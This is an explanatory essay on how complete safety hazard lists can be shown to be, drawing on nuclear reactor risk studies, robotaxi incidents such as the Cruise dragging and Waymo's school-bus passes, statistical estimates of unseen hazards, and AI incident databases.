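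A related diagram starts from an imbalance between the heat produced by the core and the heat leaving the plant. In the IAEA's example, one branch covers what could reduce the heat from the core. The analyst listed three causes for control rods moving inward, a fault in the chemical control system for extra boron in the water, and "None" for weaker slowing of neutrons. Writing "None" is useful because an assessor can see that somebody considered the possibility and can disagree.

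### What an omission costs

The Oconee analysts started with 46 potential initiating events and recorded how they handled each one, the kind of record an assessor at Toulouse would have needed. They dropped blocked cooling channels, for instance, because structures at the bottom of the vessel would keep large objects out, and they judged that smaller blockages would not affect the main risks.

Analysts then group the events that require the same response. If a pump stops for a reason nobody listed, the plant behaves much as it would if the pump had stopped for a listed reason, so the existing analysis still applies. A nuclear list can therefore omit many causes and still cover most of the risk.

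According to the IAEA, analysts who leave out an initiating event underestimate the frequency of core damage by *f* × *p*, where *f* is the event's frequency and *p* is the probability that the safety systems fail once it happens. If the omitted event happens once in a hundred years and the safety systems fail once in 10,000 times, the error is one in a million per year. But if the same event also disables some of the safety systems, so that the rest fail once in a hundred times, the error is one in 10,000 per year, which could be larger than the core damage frequency from all the listed events combined.

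The omitted events to worry about tend to be rare and specific to one plant, so earlier lists and operating records are not much help in finding them. Analysts have sometimes found them only while working on a later part of the study. The IAEA also counts the length of the lists, usually more than 40 events, as support for their completeness. That seems to me a weak argument for any list, since forty entries could all be variations on one failure, such as a stopped pump.

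### What the Lewis review said about completeness

WASH-1400 met fierce criticism, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven people, including past critics and defenders, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) concluded that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building event trees and fault trees. A real plant has perhaps billions of possible sequences, so analysts have to select a manageable number.

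They proposed a more modest standard of showing with reasonable assurance that the omitted sequences add only a little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Evidence can be used to assess completeness in this sense, though doing so also requires a believable estimate of the total risk.

The reviewers disagreed on whether WASH-1400 met the standard. Nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the risk since the study came out. Some reviewers also argued that WASH-1400's estimated rate of core melt was less than a hundred times below the rate that operating experience could already rule out, so precursors of any major type of accident the study had missed might have begun to appear. The reviewers recognised none, with the possible exception of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These members thought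 that unidentified sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to show that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed. All three were known hazards, so the dispute was over how much risk they added.

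One calculation shows how arbitrary the weights could be. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. If each rod fails once in 10,000 times and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion. If one rod's failure means that all of them fail 1% of the time, the answer is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two:

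√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They still considered the general method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted the reviewers' conclusion about the study's absolute risk figures.

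### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost its normal feedwater, the water that carries heat away through the steam generators. A relief valve on the cooling circuit opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. Coolant was escaping, but a gauge showed a high water level, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised what was happening and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor had been running at low power and the core was unharmed.

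Much the same thing happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor, from the same manufacturer, was running at nearly full power. This time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at the manufacturer had urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the instructions had not gone out, just as United's warning about Dulles had not been shared.

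Most of the sequence of events at Three Mile Island was already on the hazard lists. Loss of feedwater was a standard transient, and small coolant losses had their own categories. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits WASH-1400 with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident.

WASH-1400 found that transients, small coolant losses and human errors contributed substantially to the risk from reactors. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected this finding. Six months later, all three hazards combined in the accident at Three Mile Island.

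"Human error" was a familiar heading in hazard lists, but the lists seem not to have warned that a stuck valve can make a draining reactor look full, and that trained operators will then shut off cooling that works. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant had shown this eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Davis-Besse also weakens the reviewers' argument from the absence of precursors. They wrote a year after the event and did not name it as a possible exception. Although they were looking for signs of accidents that WASH-1400 had overlooked, and the study included most of this one, the episode still shows how easily an informed group can pass over a precursor when it is nobody's job to look for one.

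### How the NRC analyses precursors

Lewis and colleagues had recommended analysing possible precursors in the same way as WASH-1400, and in 1979 the NRC set up a programme to do it. Its first study, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, the analysts screened 19,400 event reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

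The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. The first, conditional core damage probability, applies to an event that has started. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The analyst enters both failures into a model of the plant as facts and calculates the chance that the remaining protection would have failed too. If the second generator fails once in 50 times and the operators fail to restore power in time once in 20, the event had a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging the core.

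The second measure applies to a fault discovered before any event required the faulty equipment to work. For example, if an inspector finds that a pump had been broken for six weeks, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over those weeks.

Both measures get information from events that harmed nobody. A count of core melts is zero for almost every year, while a list of precursors shows which protections keep failing and how much protection remained when they did. These events can also change later hazard lists. For example, a small leak at the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 1975 entered some later frequency estimates through the precursor study.

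The NRC still reviews event reports for accident precursors every year. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports for 2024. Analysts screened out 141 at the first stage and studied the other 24. Plant operators write these reports for the regulator, so the programme has a steadier supply than one that depends on volunteers or newspapers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events Coding Guidance* describes also using the reports to revise the frequencies of initiating events and compare them with the figures in risk studies.

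However, an analyst can calculate how close an event came to core damage only if the model includes the path between them. If the path is missing, a serious warning may get a low score or fail the first screening. Scoring AI incidents this way would first require a comparable model of how they could lead to catastrophe.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami more than twice the height the plant was designed to withstand then flooded most of them and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

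The IAEA's 1993 guide gives some idea of the hazards analysts already had on their lists, although it isn't the list for this plant. It includes earthquakes, external floods and loss of off-site power, and it discusses a blackout in which the emergency generators are also unavailable. An engineer did not need to invent a new type of hazard to foresee a flood that stops the generators.

Fukushima's operator and regulator had underestimated the height of the tsunami, and therefore the chance that one event would knock out nearly every source of power at once. They had also underestimated how long a blackout could last. In the American data that the IAEA reviewed, most power losses that began with equipment at the plant ended within half an hour. Those caused by weather or the grid lasted longer, but Fukushima had no outside power for more than a week.

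The hazard lists largely omitted damage to several reactors at once. The IAEA's guide defines an external hazard by its effects on several systems in a plant, and its sample lists have no entry for an accident at a neighboring reactor. At Fukushima, an explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to help Unit 2, and hydrogen from Unit 3 leaked into Unit 4 and exploded there. Even a careful list for each reactor can miss such hazards, because they arise from the connections between reactors.

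### Reactors without an operating history

Designers face the same problem with every new type of reactor. According to training slides from ICTP, an international physics institute in Trieste, the IAEA's design standard calls for a systematic search for a "comprehensive set of postulated initiating events". Designers must anticipate all foreseeable events that could have serious consequences and all that could happen with significant frequency. They identify these events through engineering judgement and deterministic and probabilistic analysis, so the standard does not require an accident record. The requirement is limited to foreseeable events, so some events may lie outside the set.

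How much a designer can borrow from existing hazard lists depends on how new the reactor's design is. GE Vernova's safety report on a small reactor for the UK lists postulated initiating events and groups them by frequency and type. The design is a boiling water reactor, so its engineers can start from decades of lists for similar plants and concentrate on what they have changed. The IAEA recommends EPRI's lists for a new plant only if its design and operation are reasonably similar to those of the plants that supplied the data.

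Hazards are harder to list for a molten-salt reactor. In many designs the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid, so "core melt" no longer describes an accident, and analysts can't build the list by working backwards from it. They can still start from a release of radioactive material, find out where the material is, and ask what could let it escape. They can also go through the equipment piece by piece and borrow data on pumps, valves and corrosion from other industries, as the WASH-1400 team did. But they won't have an operating record like the one that expanded the American lists from 20 categories to 37 until someone has run the reactors.

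## Automated driving: an AI record with miles to count against

Automated vehicles have quickly built up an operating record. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and most crashes are hard to overlook. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls automated vehicles the one AI field where exposure is largely known. In most others, people can count harms but not the uses that might have caused them. Aviation's argument from silence should therefore work for automated driving if it works for any AI hazard list.

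### The prompts in UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Most of it is a hazard checklist. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as a 281-page document in which each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt.

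The idea came out of an event that Underwriters Laboratories held in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the first recorded traffic death involving an automated vehicle. The writers therefore had very few accidents to learn from. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts from developers, insurers, universities, government and consumer groups approved the text after hundreds of comments. The prompts therefore probably came more from engineers' knowledge and imagination than from crash reports, much like the early lists of initiating events for reactors.

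Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, call the prompts "seeded hazard lists". A developer starts with these lists, sets aside whatever doesn't apply to its vehicle, and adds what is missing. According to the scope of the 2023 edition, which ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) publishes, the lists are "non-exhaustive" and the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient. A developer therefore can't support a claim of completeness just by answering every prompt.

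*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a member of the panel, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each hazard can be traced to the claim that deals with it and then to the evidence. Experts on the development team judge the technical substance. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the requirements, but not what is in the safety case, and the developer can keep the report private. Underwriters Laboratories sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for driving, so a developer could conform to the standard with a car that crashes too often.

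The standard does have a good way of adding new lessons to its checklist. Its panel expected to revise it every year or two, whereas ISO's standard for medical devices went twelve years between editions. Developers also have to monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the safety case's claims while the cars are in service. Koopman (2021) gives examples such as how often cars enter the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how often their sensors miss something. If a developer claims that its cars keep their distance and the indicator shows that they don't, the claim is wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

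### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required the manufacturers and operators named in its Standing General Order to file crash reports. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed the crash-reporting rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that it dropped the one-day deadline, so companies now have five days to report. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. The Automotive Service Association says certain crashes with less than $1,000 of damage no longer need a report.

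Fewer duplicates should make the data cleaner, since NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes. The damage threshold is harder to defend for a hazard list, because a scraped bumper can be a precursor to a more serious crash. Because of the threshold, a fall in reports after June 2025 may also come from the new rules rather than better driving. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticizes the amendment for doing little about companies that fail to report.

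The order also covers only crashes. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits nothing, the company has no crash to report.

### Waymo's miles and crashes

Waymo compares the crashes it has reported to NHTSA with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its figures through June 2026 are as follows.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
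| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row works out to about three serious crashes for Waymo's cars, where human drivers would be expected to have about 58 over the same distance. Even with so few crashes, luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because Waymo's cars would average about nine at the top of the 95% confidence interval.

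Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the "any reported injury" row, it also adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. These adjustments are debatable, but they seem unlikely to explain a nineteenfold difference in serious crashes.

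### The Cruise pedestrian dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green, both cars moved off, and a pedestrian began crossing ahead of them against her signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an outside review that Cruise commissioned. Times are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

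- **−7.9 seconds:** She entered the crosswalk. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.
- **−4.8 seconds:** The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that the two might collide.
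- **−2.9 seconds:** The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.
- **−0.78 seconds:** She came into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her completely. The car braked too late and hit her at 18.6 mph.
- **+1.8 seconds:** The robotaxi stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, and it dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

She survived with severe injuries. The car pulled over because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to leave the traffic lane after a crash of that kind. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from detecting this (Carrier Management, 2024). A side camera showed her legs the whole time. The review found no hardware or software fault, so the program apparently ran as written and did the wrong thing. MOD's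 general checklist had no specific entry for that possibility.

Existing lists included the parts of this accident. Fratrik and Nneji's 2020 outline of UL 4600 includes pedestrians, incidents, and responses to abnormal conditions. California law already required drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Cruise's engineers had also programmed a response to side impacts. But a heading such as "pedestrians" would not have led them to plan for a case in which another car knocks a person into the robotaxi's path, the software stops tracking that person, and the robotaxi is about to move with the person trapped underneath.

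After a pedestrian was hit and thrown into another lane, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, answers that such an event is quite foreseeable. He also suspects that Cruise made its cars pull over so quickly because the public and city officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking the streets. If so, a remedy for one known hazard helped to create another, which a team can easily miss when it works through a checklist one entry at a time.

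The reporting system did not work well either. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators the next day, but its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both left it out. Cruise first mentioned it in the 30-day report, on 2 November, after California had suspended its permits. For a month, the federal record of this crash lacked the detail that designers at other companies most needed.

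Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it cited a statement that an updated car would have stayed still. It had also reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision. The recall did not address the acceleration towards the crosswalk, which Koopman considers an equally important lesson.

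Cruise has since gone out of business, so the lesson is useful only if other companies and regulators adopt it. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) has a heading for how its system behaves after a crash. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) would have regulators check whether an applicant has disclosed plausible significant risks to vulnerable road users. With either document, engineers would still have to think of the possibility that a person is under the car.

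### Waymo and school buses

Encountering a stopped school bus is a realistic scenario. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop while a bus has its signals on and children are boarding, but human drivers often don't. PBIC's *Preventing Pedestrian Injuries and Deaths Among School Bus Riders* cites a 2019 survey that counted more than 95,000 vehicles illegally passing buses in one day across 39 states.

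In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA cited a media report when it opened an investigation in October (Michigan Public, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 similar cases there. Waymo found that its cars might slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five more cases in November after the update. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

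On 12 January 2026, another car passed a school bus in Austin, in a way the earlier cases would not have suggested. The federal accident investigator, NTSB, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car correctly stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did. It then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan asking "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

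Waymo clearly had this hazard on its list, since it had written a question about it for its remote staff, but it relied on a person a thousand miles away to answer correctly. Any assessor would have ticked a checklist entry that read "school buses". After January, a more useful entry would be "remote agent wrongly clears the car to pass".

None of these cases involved a collision, according to Waymo's chief safety officer in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). They were near misses, so the crash-reporting order would not have revealed them. A television station and a school district revealed them instead, and the bus in the January case had cameras that film passing cars. A district without such cameras might have had the same problem without any evidence of it.

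Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. To check this, a researcher would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers had each encountered. Total mileage is not much help, because a car can drive all summer in Austin without meeting a school bus. Even automated driving, the AI field with the best exposure data, may lack the right data for a particular hazard.

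### What a given number of miles can rule out

The formula for uneventful flights also works for miles. Let *r* be the average number of times a hazard occurs per mile, and *T* the number of miles driven. If the chance is the same on every mile and the events are independent, the probability that the fleet has never met the hazard is

P(unseen) = exp(−*rT*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. For a hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles, 50 million miles give *rT* = 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. There is a 61% chance that the fleet hasn't seen it yet.

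Waymo drove roughly that far in the second quarter of 2026, since its total at the end of March was just over 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). Over the full 271.3 million miles, the chance of missing such a hazard falls to about 7%, but for a hazard that occurs once per billion miles it is still 76%.

The same formula gives a rule of thumb for the upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet occurred. Setting exp(−*rT*) equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*. If a type of event has never happened in 271.3 million miles, its rate is below about once per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence.

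Individual cities have far less data. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. At the local human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. They would have had a 15% chance of having none (exp(−1.9)), so the Atlanta figure is encouraging but weak evidence. Waymo (2025) left the city out of its September 2025 comparisons because it had too few miles there.

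Both formulas apply to a hazard that somebody has already named. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, concerns the ones nobody has named. Suppose an analyst sorts *N* recorded events into types, and *n*₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is then approximately

P(new type) ≈ *n*₁/*N*

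With 400 events and 20 types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 20/400, or 5%. If you remove one of the 400 events at random, the chance that its type appears nowhere else in the record is 20 in 400, and the next event is in much the same position as the one removed.

The Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how finely the analyst sorts the events. On its website, Waymo sorts 79 of its airbag crashes into seven types, including "all others". None of the seven has exactly one crash, so the estimate is zero. Yet one type, single-vehicle crashes, contains no Waymo crashes, although human drivers would have had about 54. A crash of that type would therefore be new to Waymo's record. If the analyst instead describes every crash in full detail, each one is unique and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is informative only if the types are about as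 specific as the fixes engineers would make.

Even when the estimate is low, new types of event could also cause most of the harm, because the formula counts events without regard to severity. Suppose that 95 of the next 100 events are of familiar types and do $10,000 of damage each, while five are new and do $1 million each. The new ones then cause 84% of the damage. Such a gap is plausible because engineers fix the problems they have seen, and the worst accidents often require several unlikely things to happen together. The pedestrian in the Cruise accident reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

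### New software and new cities

All three calculations assume that the fleet and its surroundings stay the same. When Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025, the earlier miles became evidence about a slightly different driver. A strict analyst would start again with *T* = 0. After ten million further miles without a given event, the 3/*T* rule would exclude only rates above about one per 3.3 million miles. A lenient analyst would keep all the old miles, reasoning that most of the car's behaviour hasn't changed. The right number of miles to keep is somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from crash counts. An update can also introduce a hazard that the old software never had.

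A new city changes the hazards the cars meet. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snow. The 271.3 million miles therefore provide almost no evidence about hazards that depend on snow. Waymo's discussions with the Austin school district about collecting data on "various light patterns" suggest that even differences among school buses matter.

The incidents are not independent because the cars share software. If one car misreads a type of bus, thousands of others probably will too, so Austin's 19 reports are better evidence of a few shared faults than of 19 separate ones. Such faults can also stay hidden for a long time and then appear many times in a week, for example when a school term starts. The formulas treat each mile as independent, so their results will overstate certainty when many miles repeat the same conditions.

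Sorting incidents consistently also becomes harder as the system changes. An analyst might group the January school-bus case with the earlier illegal passes, or count it as a new type because a remote agent made the mistake. The Good-Turing estimate would depend on that choice.

### Rare surprises and average crash rates

Koopman argues that robotaxis will keep meeting severe situations that their designers considered unforeseeable, and that without a human driver there are many opportunities for a disastrous decision. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 different hazards each occur once per billion miles. Each is negligible by itself, but together they occur once per million miles. After Waymo's 271 million miles, a fleet would have met about 238 of them, less than a quarter. Even if engineers fixed every one perfectly, 762 would remain, and the fleet would still meet a new one about every 1.3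 million miles.

The Good-Turing estimate would show this if the analyst sorted the events well. Around 207 of the 271 events would be of types seen only once, giving a 76% chance that the next event would be of a new type. A developer that published this ratio for its crashes and near misses, along with its type definitions, would give outsiders better evidence about completeness than mileage alone.

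Developers reply that safety should be judged by how many people get hurt. A crash rate includes crashes from every cause, including causes no one had listed. Cruise's chief executive cited the company's overall safety record when he kept the fleet running after the dragging, which he called an "extremely rare event". Waymo has much better figures, and on total harm the reply is largely convincing. If rare surprises often caused serious injuries on the roads where Waymo drives, it would have had more serious crashes than the roughly three on record.

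In a talk on robotaxi safety, Koopman (2024) argues that average statistics are irrelevant to whether a particular car drove negligently, because being a good driver doesn't entitle anyone to run red lights. On this view, Waymo's low crash rate doesn't excuse passing a school bus, and Cruise's car should have slowed for the pedestrian whatever its record.

The crash rate is also weak evidence about very rare disasters. A faulty update that made thousands of cars malfunction at once would be a single event, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet shows little about how likely it is. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have made a related point about the rarity of catastrophic crashes and noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

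Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. It has little choice, because a new release has no driverless miles on public roads when the company has to decide.

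## AI incident repositories: what they record and what they miss

Outside automated driving, few AI developers have to tell the public when their systems cause harm. Volunteers, researchers and the OECD have tried to fill part of this gap by compiling incident repositories, mostly from news reports. Three of them cover AI in general: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

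Sean McGregor began work on the AIID in 2018, with aviation as one of his models. He recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies were repeating each other's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. He wanted AI developers to have the kind of shared record that TWA's pilots lacked in 1974, when only United knew about the danger at Dulles.

### How an event gets in

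Anyone can send the AIID a news article or other public document. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Near misses count, such as Uber's test cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains two further labels. An "issue" is a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected, and a "variant" repeats a known incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harm.

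The AI Incident Database records very different kinds of incidents. On 21 September 2026 its front page showed five recent entries. In one, a medical transcription tool had added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. In another, a man had allegedly made sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour. Two concerned police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they were involved with, and the fifth concerned a knife attacker who reportedly planned his crime with ChatGPT. The plate readers presumably worked as designed, so an engineer studying how such software fails would learn little from those two entries. Although the entries were new to the database, one of the police cases had been in the news in 2022 and the knife attack took place in 2024.

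The OECD uses software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in September 2025:

1. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day carry an AI-related tag.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and "AI hazards", where it plausibly could have.
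3. The models then classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm and the country.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

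AIAAIC's curators work by hand and cover a wider range of material, including controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. This definition excludes any failure that a company keeps to itself, however serious.

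### Why the totals differ

Several research teams have counted the entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a full download of the AIID. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used both the AIID and the OECD monitor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) built the largest collection by merging all three repositories and keeping incidents recorded since 2016.

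| Collection | Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 10 March 2025 | 962 incidents, from 4,743 reports | Richards and colleagues |
| AIID | First half of 2026 | 1,460 incidents | Mengesha and colleagues |
| OECD monitor | First half of 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIID and AIAAIC, merged | September 2026 | 2,872 incidents | Allmendinger and colleagues |
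| All three, merged | September 2026 | 9,001 incidents | Allmendinger and colleagues |

By 21 September 2026, the AIID's incident identifiers had reached 1697, which roughly caps the number of incidents it holds. If it has at most about 1,700, then more than a thousand of the 2,872 incidents must be in AIAAIC but not in the AIID.

The OECD's total is much larger mainly because software can process far more news than a few editors can. Its rate of growth is uncertain, because the OECD gives two figures on the same page: "around 10" incidents and hazards a day, and an average of 30. A trade article, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, reports about 330 a month, or 11 a day, which fits the lower figure.

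Some events appear in these totals more than once. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A serious accident can produce news for years, as investigators report, regulators act and victims sue. The Cruise dragging, for example, was still in the news weeks later.

Merging the repositories removes only some of the duplicates. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then looked for similar wording among records dated within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to identify which ones described the same event. Uncertain cases were to be kept separate, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This rule is sensible for preserving information, but it makes the total number of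 incidents too high.

Other entries make the count too low by combining many harms. A single AIID entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Another covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors could have treated the harm to each Dutch family as its own incident. So it would be a mistake to use 9,001 as a count of harmful events.

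### What the overlap between lists can show

Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how much both have missed. The method is called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals. Suppose one list has *n*₁ = 1,000 incidents, another has *n*₂ = 500, and *m* = 250 are on both. The first list has caught half of the second list's incidents. If it catches half of all incidents, the total is about

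N ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 1,000 × 500 / 250 = 2,000

This method would be very useful for a completeness claim because it estimates how many incidents nobody has listed. But the formula requires independent lists, and AI repositories rely on much the same newspapers. Suppose that 10,000 incidents occurred and journalists covered 2,000 of them. Both lists would draw on those 2,000, so the formula would estimate a total of 2,000 regardless of how many incidents went uncovered.

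Aviation has the same problem, even though its data are far better. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines records from many national authorities into 279,485 separate occurrences. More than one authority recorded 10,757 of them. The corpus can be used to measure how often authorities disagree about an event, but not to estimate how many events they all missed, because the two worldwide compilations that could have served as independent lists are already part of the data.

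### What the news leaves out

Richards and colleagues describe several biases in the AIID. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, almost all the reports are in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of these submitters reported ending the search for articles about an incident when they offered nothing new or when time ran out. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor guide even to how much attention it received. Slow or scattered harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects good applicants, are easy to miss altogether.

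Near misses are even less likely to make the news. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so even companies that watch their own systems closely do not detect everything automatically.

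A news story also rarely explains why a system failed. In 2023 the AIID's editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved, hoping to get technical detail. By March 2025, 48 of the 962 incidents had a tagged response, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Most recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or remarks a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson. Only about five were proactive statements from the company responsible. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and a security firm published another after its robot collided with a 16-month-old boy. Those companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned.

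The best causal account that Richards and colleagues mention is another researcher's analysis of the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. He identified twenty-four sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. He could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports, which they often do for transport accidents but almost never for chatbot incidents.

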